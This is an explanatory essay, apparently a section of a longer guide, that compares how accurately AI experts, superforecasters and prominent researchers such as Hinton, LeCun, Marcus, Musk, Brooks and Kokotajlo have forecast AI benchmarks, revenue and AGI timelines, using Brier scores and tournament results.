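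Specialty seems to make little difference to forecasts. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked a similar question of AI specialists, whose median date was 2061, and robotics specialists, whose median was 2065. Grace and colleagues compare these dates with 2057 for the machine-learning researchers in their own survey, which is slightly earlier than that survey's pooled date of 2061. A special interest in AGI may matter more. Walsh noticed that AGI specialists were the keenest to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey, and that only 29 of its 170 respondents came from the list of most-cited AI researchers. He guessed that a broader group would be more cautious, and the dates from his survey were about two decades later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040.

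The region where researchers took their first degree predicted their forecasts better than their citations or experience did. Technical knowledge is unlikely to explain the 44-year gap between regional groups in 2016, since both groups published at the same two conferences and many of the Asian respondents worked or studied outside Asia. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in 10 or 11 years. Their forecasts differed by about ten years for surgeons and shop assistants, and by much more for "every task". People probably answer such an abstract question according to their general attitude to technology, which may differ between countries.

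These surveys compare researchers' forecast dates but can't measure how accurate they are. Highly cited researchers could have better judgement and still give the same average date as other researchers, for instance if fewer of them gave absurd answers. But counting only the most eminent respondents probably wouldn't change the survey's date much. It is therefore a less serious weakness of the 2023 sample that researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average person Grace and colleagues contacted.

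### Three laureates with one prize

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the Turing Award, so comparing their forecasts is a convenient way to test what an outsider can learn from a credential. Hinton's range for AI more intelligent than people ends in 2036. Bengio wrote in 2023 that superhuman AI was probably five to 20 years away, or between 2028 and 2043. LeCun names no year, but suppose he expects AGI only after 2036.

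An outsider can treat each forecast as evidence and give it a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of hearing that forecast if AGI really will arrive by 2036, divided by the probability of hearing it if AGI won't. She then multiplies her existing odds by the ratio. Suppose she starts at even odds and thinks a Turing laureate is three times as likely to predict AGI by 2036 if that is true as if it is false. Hinton's forecast moves her from 1:1 to 3:1. LeCun's forecast has the opposite ratio, one third, and takes her back to where she started:

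3 × 1/3 = 1

The answer would be the same if the prize made its holders ten times as likely to be right as wrong, because 10 × 1/10 is also 1. The award supports both forecasts equally, however strong that support is, so it gives no reason to prefer either one.

Bengio's range includes years on both sides of 2036, so he doesn't break the tie. Even if he had clearly agreed with Hinton, his support would count for less than an independent forecast, because the two men have followed the same research for decades.

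The three people with the best claim to have mastered deep learning give different dates for AGI, which suggests that such mastery isn't enough to predict when it will arrive. A ratio of three was therefore probably too generous. To choose between Hinton and LeCun, an outsider has to look at something they don't share, such as their arguments or past predictions.

### Judging outside one's field

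The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls experts who pass judgement on questions outside their own field trespassers. One of his examples in *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019) is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a medical treatment. People who succeed in one field learn to trust their judgement, but they may not know enough about another field to notice their mistakes there. Ballantyne thinks that trespassers who recognise this should usually become less confident.

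By Ballantyne's standard, a deep-learning pioneer who predicts mass unemployment is trespassing on economics, and an economist who says what neural networks will never learn is trespassing on machine learning. One reply is that no field specializes in when transformative AI will arrive, so nobody is fully an expert on the question. Ballantyne discusses questions that need evidence and methods from several disciplines, and anyone who tackles such a question alone will be trespassing on at least one of them.

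This is a fair defence of AI researchers against the charge that they in particular should keep quiet, but it doesn't give them reason to be more confident. If nobody has all the relevant expertise, everyone has reason to be less sure, including superforecasters, whose special skill covers only one of the six parts.

An expert's expertise may also cover only some of their claims. When Hassabis says that today's models can't learn continuously, he is describing systems that his own company builds. His date for AGI adds a guess about how soon someone will solve that problem, and he has much less experience with unsolved problems. A hospital manager might be better able than Hassabis to predict when hospitals will replace their doctors.

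## Have AI experts forecast AI progress better than other people?

Forecasts that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2045 can't be scored yet, but many shorter-term forecasts about AI now can. In the largest comparison, experts predicted recent AI progress more accurately than superforecasters, though both groups underestimated its speed. When the comparison includes other subjects, the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters. It is also unclear whether people who predict AI test scores well are any better than others at predicting when AGI will arrive.

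### How to score a probability

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast:

Brier score = (outcome − probability)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible forecast scores 1, so lower is better. Suppose three people forecast an event that then happens:

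| Forecast | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | (1 − 0.097)² | 0.82 |
| 24.6% | (1 − 0.246)² | 0.57 |
| 50% | (1 − 0.5)² | 0.25 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question always gets a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who regularly scores worse than that would have done better by answering 50% every time.

The formula also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 25% chance can expect a score of about 0.19 if she gives that figure. If she rounds it down to zero, she can expect a worse score of 0.25.

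A single bad score is weak evidence of poor judgment. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of ten events a 10% chance, and exactly one of them happens. She scores 0.81 on that event, but her average over all ten is a much better 0.09. Researchers therefore need to score forecasters on many questions, preferably about events that don't share a cause.

Forecasting tournaments also need questions with clear answers. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that such well-defined questions don't represent the messiness of real situations. When AI will transform the economy is an especially messy question.

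### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, and it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with the Institute. Some accounts swap the two numbers, but Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the pre-tournament survey, so there can't have been only 80.

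The Forecasting Research Institute found the experts through advertisements, university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes such threats seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader who quotes the full report in a comment on the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Eight of the 14 biology experts were graduate students. The results therefore can't show how well a typical AI professor forecasts.

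Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, read one another's arguments and tried to change one another's minds, with bonus payments for persuasive reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of discussion.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of them concerned well-known tests of AI. Three of these tests were MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects), and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in which AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in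 the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. The last two columns show scores calculated from those probabilities with the Brier formula.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' score | Superforecasters' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.32 | 0.64 |
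| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The experts did better on all four, but both groups did much worse than 0.25. That comparison is a little harsh, because a test has many possible scores and few forecasters would put half their probability on the right one. All four results also happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected at answering difficult questions. Anyone who misjudged that improvement would probably have missed all four, so they are much weaker evidence than four unrelated results would be.

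The experts' advantage did not hold across all 38 questions. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

One reason is that the experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but machines removed only 0.01 million.

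In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but that progress came only in AI. The AI experts may have known something the superforecasters missed, or they may have shared a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI. With only four AI results, all of them related, we can't tell which explanation is right.

Both groups clearly beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose average accuracy would have put them at about the third percentile of tournament participants. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The questions favored both rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

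Pooling forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, an advantage more than five times the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. But it was no more accurate than the rule that continued the trend.

### Accuracy today and beliefs about 2100

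The Institute had hoped to learn from short-term results whose long-term views deserve trust. Those views differed greatly. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe before 2100 would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 6% chance of human extinction by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about the danger from AI.

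Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of these risks. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. This doesn't show that the two sides are equally likely to be right, because the accuracy scores combined questions about AI, energy and weapons, and averaging them could have hidden a special talent for forecasting AI.

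Karger and colleagues found another reason the near-term questions could not settle the argument. The participants who worried most about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but fairly ordinary ones for the next few years. People who make the same forecasts for 2024 get the same score, even if they disagree about 2100. Karger and colleagues suspect that people feel freer to look for evidence that confirms their views when they don't risk being embarrassed by the results soon.

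The same problem affects the tournament question closest to an AGI forecast, which was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. Their forecasts will score 0.0081 and 0.0001 if he doesn't, which are both excellent, or 0.83 and 0.98 if he does, which are both terrible. Either way, an outsider would learn little about which group to believe next time.

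### Did later contests give the same answer?

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, had begun a smaller series of contests in 2021, also with questions about MATH and MMLU. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters on the forecasting site Hypermind underestimated progress most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, were the best calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.) By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

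*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the opposite ranking, with experts underestimating progress by more. But the sentence it quotes from Steinhardt in support only compares progress with what forecasters expected, and doesn't mention a difference between groups. The account by Sarma and colleagues is probably right, because it is more detailed and agrees with the XPT results, though both accounts are second-hand.

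Experts on the Institute's newer panel, LEAP, have also underestimated AI progress so far. In its fourth survey, which closed on December 20, 2025, they forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

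This miss looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the section contained only 15 problems, so a forecast of 14% meant about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. The four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but together they had solved three different ones. Going from three problems to five is a smaller gain in what AI can do than the rise from 7% to 33% suggests. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a few lucky answers can greatly change the score on such a short test.

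Other LEAP forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AGI and sits on the LEAP panel, says AI experts did better than superforecasters and the public, but still usually expected slower progress than occurred.

- **FrontierMath**, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Todd forecast a score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' forecasts. AI had passed 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.
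- **Revenue.** Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. They were at $100 billion by July.
- **Use at work.** Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.

However, scoring forecasts before their deadline creates a bias. We know a panellist's forecast for December 2026 was too low as soon as AI passes the predicted level, but we can't know it was too high until the year ends. An early review will therefore find mostly forecasts that were too low, even if just as many later prove too high. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may prove too high. This bias doesn't affect the forecast of AI use at work, because its date has passed.

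Experts also had less of an advantage in LEAP than in the XPT. On most questions in LEAP's fourth survey, experts and superforecasters expected about the same amount of progress, and where they differed, experts usually expected more. By late 2025, superforecasters had seen three years of rapid progress since ChatGPT, so experts may have had less relevant knowledge that superforecasters lacked.

### A crowd that already expected fast progress

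The people in these contests had mixed views about AI, whereas short timelines were normal among the 421 participants in a survey by AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public. They made forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year, and Epoch AI compared the forecasts with what happened. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Nearly three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had no more than five years of it.

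| Question | Level when the survey opened or soon after | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
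| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concluded that the group was mostly right about benchmarks. It was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and much too low on Cybench. The OSWorld forecast looks worse now because Epoch AI later corrected the result from 66.3% to 72.6%. The tests were also imperfect measures. For example, OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, and the RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks.

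The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly because errors cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those made afterwards were about 10% too high. The overall median fell between the two, very close to the actual result.

The group did less well outside the benchmarks, when it forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is no better than the score from answering 50% each time. Many participants had doubted that AI could meaningfully help non-experts with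 such weapons.

The most striking miss was on revenue. Many participants expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey form gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That does not fully explain the miss, because even three times the true figure is only $19.2 billion. Participants were also overconfident about revenue. The ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer did so only 58% of the time, compared with 70% to 87% on the benchmarks.

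But they expected public concern about AI to grow more than it did. Some thought job losses and safety fears would make AI a leading public worry during 2025, yet the share of Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem barely changed. People who follow AI every day may overestimate how much others think about it.

The AI Digest participants forecast benchmark results more accurately than the XPT participants had, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The AI Digest participants forecast only about a year ahead, after two years of rapid progress, while the XPT participants forecast two or three years ahead from 2022. AI Digest also had no matching group of superforecasters or senior researchers, so its survey can't show whether knowledge of AI improved the forecasts.

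### Older forecasts of milestones and human-level AI

The ESPAI surveys allow a longer test because they include researchers' forecasts of when AI would reach particular milestones. In 2016, researchers expected AI to outperform people at translating languages by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving trucks by 2027. ChatGPT could write a decent school essay by the end of 2022, so the essay forecast was probably a few years too late. The translation forecast was roughly right, and the date for trucks has not yet come.

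The largest miss so far is in mathematics. In the December 2024 round, the researchers' median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Levent Alpoge and Claude followed with their proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20. A week later, the proof had passed a series of independent technical checks by Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to the Russian edition of Inc. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has not yet accepted it.

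If either proof is correct, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. A strict judge might not count the Riemann proof because a human mathematician also worked on it, but few of the researchers surveyed in 2024 can have expected even a joint proof by now.

One early milestone doesn't prove that a set of median dates was wrong, because about half of the milestones should come before their median dates. A proper test would count how many of the dozens of ESPAI milestones came early and how many came late. Even then, the result in 2026 would lean towards finding the dates too late, like an early review of LEAP, because a milestone forecast for the 2040s can already have come early but can't yet have come late.

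Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 forecasts of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the forecasts predicted that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they were made. Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, and people often cited this as proof that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the subject.

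That conclusion came from a spreadsheet error, which Katja Grace found when she re-examined the data. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. In her corrected analysis the groups did differ, and people who worked specifically on AGI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did. We still can't tell from these forecasts whether any group was more accurate, because every forecast whose date has passed was wrong and the rest are still open. The old forecasts are, however, a reason to distrust confident predictions of AGI in about 20 years.

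### Does faster progress on tests mean an earlier AGI?

Most forecasters underestimated AI's test results, which could be taken as evidence for short timelines. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* makes a cautious version of this argument. The AI Digest participants had a median date of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on benchmarks, which "naively" suggests that AI is roughly on course for HLMI in 2030.

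Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference was small enough to be chance. Those with shorter timelines tended to expect higher scores, but the two groups' forecasts were too close for one year's results to favour either. Because both groups predicted the benchmarks about equally well, we can't use that accuracy to judge whose HLMI dates are right.

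Someone can expect rapid gains on tests and still have a long timeline if she thinks tests are a poor guide to real work. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil at the time of their public exchange about timelines. A surprisingly high score is strong evidence against long timelines that were based on slow progress in tests, but little evidence against those based on doubts about the tests.

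Suppose an outsider thinks AGI has a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, and AI then scores higher on benchmarks than nearly everyone forecast. If she thinks this surprise was one and a half times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't, her odds rise from 1:3 to 1.5:3, or a probability of 33%. If she thinks it was equally likely either way, her probability stays at 25%.

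Forecasts about the use of AI avoid part of this problem, and they have often been too low as well. Revenue, which reflects what customers will pay for rather than benchmark scores, grew faster than even the AI Digest participants expected. Epoch AI treats this revenue growth as a possible exception to Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models have become more impressive at the pace short-timeline forecasters predicted, but more useful at the pace long-timeline forecasters predicted.

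But revenue can grow fivefold from a small base without changing most people's jobs. Todd thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, but he says most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

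## How have the predictions of well-known researchers turned out?

Forecasting contests mostly measure groups, but people deciding whom to believe usually look at a famous person's past predictions. A prediction can be scored fairly only if it has a date, an outcome others can check, and a traceable original source. The same rules have to apply to both camps. Someone who says only that deep learning has limits deserves no credit for avoiding a mistake because, unlike a prediction that AGI will arrive by 2025, that claim can't turn out to be wrong.

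| Person and date | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Wrong |
| Marvin Minsky, 1970 | A machine as intelligent as an average person | 1973 to 1978 | Not scored, because he disputed the quotation |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning does better than radiologists | 2021 | Wrong for the job as a whole |
| Rodney Brooks, 2018 | A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Right by his own grading, but debatable |
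| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Text-trained models never learn a simple fact about tables | Never | Wrong by 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | No date | Can't be scored |
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| Gary Marcus, start of 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Wrong for software in general |

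### Predictions that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. That is close to the modern definition of HLMI, and by 1985 AI was nowhere near it. A few years earlier, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, almost 30 years later than they had predicted.

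People often quote Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as telling Life magazine in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later said that the reporter, Brad Darrach, had misquoted him. Without independent confirmation of the quote, it would be unfair to count it against him. But Darrach also reported that other researchers commonly said they would need 15 years, and they were wrong too.

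Hinton's best-known failed prediction is from 2016, when he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years. He added that it might take ten, which most retellings leave out. The website AI Forecast Ledger counts the prediction as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), citing figures that show the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024.

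Those figures show that Hinton's career advice was bad, but they don't directly test his forecast. He said that software would do better than radiologists, and hospitals could keep hiring them even if software read some scans more accurately. The job also involves more than reading scans. In 2022 Marcus pointed out that AI systems for radiology relied mostly on images and made little use of patients' written histories. Hinton seems to have treated success at the most measurable part of a job as success at the whole job, a mistake that is still common in forecasts of AGI.

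Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, said in April 2024 that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor, who grades AI predictions every year, calls this mostly false in *2025 in AI predictions*, though she notes that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) gives the end of 2027 as Musk's most recent date for AI that can do anything digital at a superhuman level. Marcus says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars against the first of these forecasts and again against the last, and got no reply.

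In April 2024, Musk's forecast put the event about 20 months away. In August 2026, his forecast put it 16 months away, only four months closer after 28 months, although his definition had also changed a little. Moving a predicted date later isn't necessarily a sign of bad forecasting, as Ana's example showed, but a forecast of "next year for sure" leaves no probability for later years.

Amodei's prediction is harder to grade. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code he meant. Taylor marks this as false "in the relevant sense" and rejects the number of lines as a measure. AI could write 90% of the lines in a program while people made all the difficult decisions. In October 2025 Amodei said AI was already writing that share of the code inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. His prediction was clearly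 too early for the software industry as a whole, but he may have been roughly right about his own company.

### What the sceptics got right and wrong

In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in Nautilus, the essay his critics quote most often. He argued that AI "may already" be running into limits, a more cautious claim than the title, which sounds like a forecast that progress was about to stop. OpenAI researchers had found that language models' text predictions improved in a regular pattern as the models grew. Marcus replied that predicting words is different from understanding them, and that such patterns can end, as Moore's law arguably did after decades. He also cited research in which larger models improved little at truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

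The next four years would have badly surprised anyone who took the title literally. One of Marcus's examples was a story in which somebody adds a spoonful of grape juice to cranberry juice. In the continuation written by the language model GPT-3, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Later models continued stories like this correctly, and AI now does research-level mathematics.

Marcus regards the essay as a success. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. He also argues that the shift to models that spend longer reasoning before they answer confirms his view that pure LLMs would need new techniques. He has a point, since companies did stop relying on size alone. But reasoning models are also deep-learning systems, so their success is poor evidence that deep learning had hit a wall. In Fortune (2025) he wrote that he "always knew it couldn't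 last forever". That belief did not include a date, so it would have been consistent with scaling failing in 2023 or in 2060.

In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when you push it, because this is too obvious for any text to explain. Little more than a year later, GPT-4 could easily say what happens to the object. A prediction that something will never happen can be refuted by a single counterexample, so it doesn't need a deadline. LeCun could still be right that LLMs lack a proper world model, but his example was wrong, and that should make people more cautious about similar claims of what LLMs will never do.

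Sceptics have done better when they gave dates. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his forecasts by confidence. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of the 17 high-confidence forecasts came true. He correctly predicted that AGI would not arrive, that AI would continue to hallucinate, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce.

But many of these predictions were easy. Marcus was also highly confident that copyright lawsuits would continue and that the United States would still have little AI regulation. Someone who knew nothing about AI could have scored well by assuming that most things would stay the same for a year. His count also leaves out his less confident forecasts. One was that the valuations of major AI companies could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion in April to $500 billion in October.

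Grades can also depend on how a judge reads the wording. Marcus considered all seven of his main predictions for 2024 "pretty much right", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3 model. One was that there would be no massive advance, by which he meant no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but it introduced reasoning models. A judge who thinks these were a massive advance would mark the prediction wrong, while Marcus can fairly reply that he had named GPT-5 as the test and that many people expected it that year.

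On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published predictions with specific dates about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic.

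He mostly predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. For example, he said that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. Such predictions are useful against hype, but they count as correct even if the event happens 50 years later or never. Testing how well he judged the speed of progress also requires a latest date, which he gave for only some predictions.

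Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts LLMs as that thing, though he admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea it would be LLMs. He is grading himself generously, because LLMs are a form of deep learning.

In August 2026, Brooks retired his long tables of predictions. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) graded seven predictions before their dates arrived, including one that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 big American cities before 2028. Waymo, the leading company, planned to be in ten by the end of 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold within a year to prove him wrong. Brooks also relaxed his definition to include taxis that people can assist remotely, which made his prediction easier to refute. He will probably be right, but the delay of driverless taxis and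 household robots is weak evidence of how soon software will be able to do office work or AI research. His predictions most closely related to AGI, such as that no robot will seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048, are still unresolved.

### What public bets add

People who bet on a prediction have to agree on its wording before they know the result. At the end of 2024 Marcus made such a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

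Three of the ten tasks are a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Nobel-calibre discovery, all with little or no human help. The other seven aren't enough to win, so AI has to manage at least one of these three. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. At those stakes, Brundage would break even only with a 91% chance of winning:

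20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 2,000) = 0.91

The odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, but both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The loser therefore gives up only the choice of charity. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* reports that 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance in January 2025. If Marcus wins, the result will be strong evidence against Brundage's confidence but weak evidence for Marcus's wider views, because most forecasters already expected him to win.

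Another bet has gone worse for those who expected slower progress. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of AI milestones would happen before 2026. One milestone was a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. By February 2025, traders on the prediction market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put their chance of winning at 8%.

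### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He foresaw AI that reasons step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten says he got everything right, with some exceptions. He expected the export limits in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not appear.

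Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like" has an impressive record for five years of detailed forecasts, but the praise comes from Scott Alexander, who later wrote *AI 2027* with him. The essay is also famous because its forecasts turned out well. Other people who followed AI closely in 2021 may have had similar expectations without publishing them, and readers have forgotten most of the scenarios that failed.

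AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, much more systematically. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the speed of real progress as a percentage of the speed in the scenario, so 50% means half as fast. It put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. By July 2026 the group had raised this to about 75%.

The results for individual measures varied widely. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, were predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. The authors compared growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete with two forecasts. The pace was 104% of one path from their 2025 model, but 66% of the path they had originally published in a graph that contained an error.

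The worst-scoring prediction, at 17%, was about how much AI speeds up software research. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the low score mostly reflects a change in their estimate of the starting point. To use invented numbers, suppose they had expected the speed-up to grow from 1.2 to 1.4 times, but later decided that it had grown from 1.05 to 1.23. The true gain of 0.18 is close to the predicted 0.2, but measured from the original starting point of 1.2, the gain is only 0.03, or 15% of the prediction. The authors had published the prediction before a METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and AI Futures Project concedes that its early estimate was too high.

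The choice of average also matters. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, and most of those were on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84% for 2025. The forecasters preferred to average by category, which gives a less flattering 58% to 66%, because they did not want computing power to dominate the result.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* judged the predictions without numbers more leniently and considered most of them on pace. The scenario gives the leading company a lead of three to nine months, while the post estimates the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that the post never said which company was ahead. The post also admits that one passage in the scenario, on how companies train models to follow written rules, described what was already happening when the scenario was published. Other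 passages can't be graded. In a comment on LessWrong's copy of the post, a reader pointed out that nobody can check a claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the goals its makers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors expect computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, and adjusting for this moves their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both calculations assume that an acceleration nobody has seen before will run at the same fraction of the scenario's pace as ordinary progress did in 2025.

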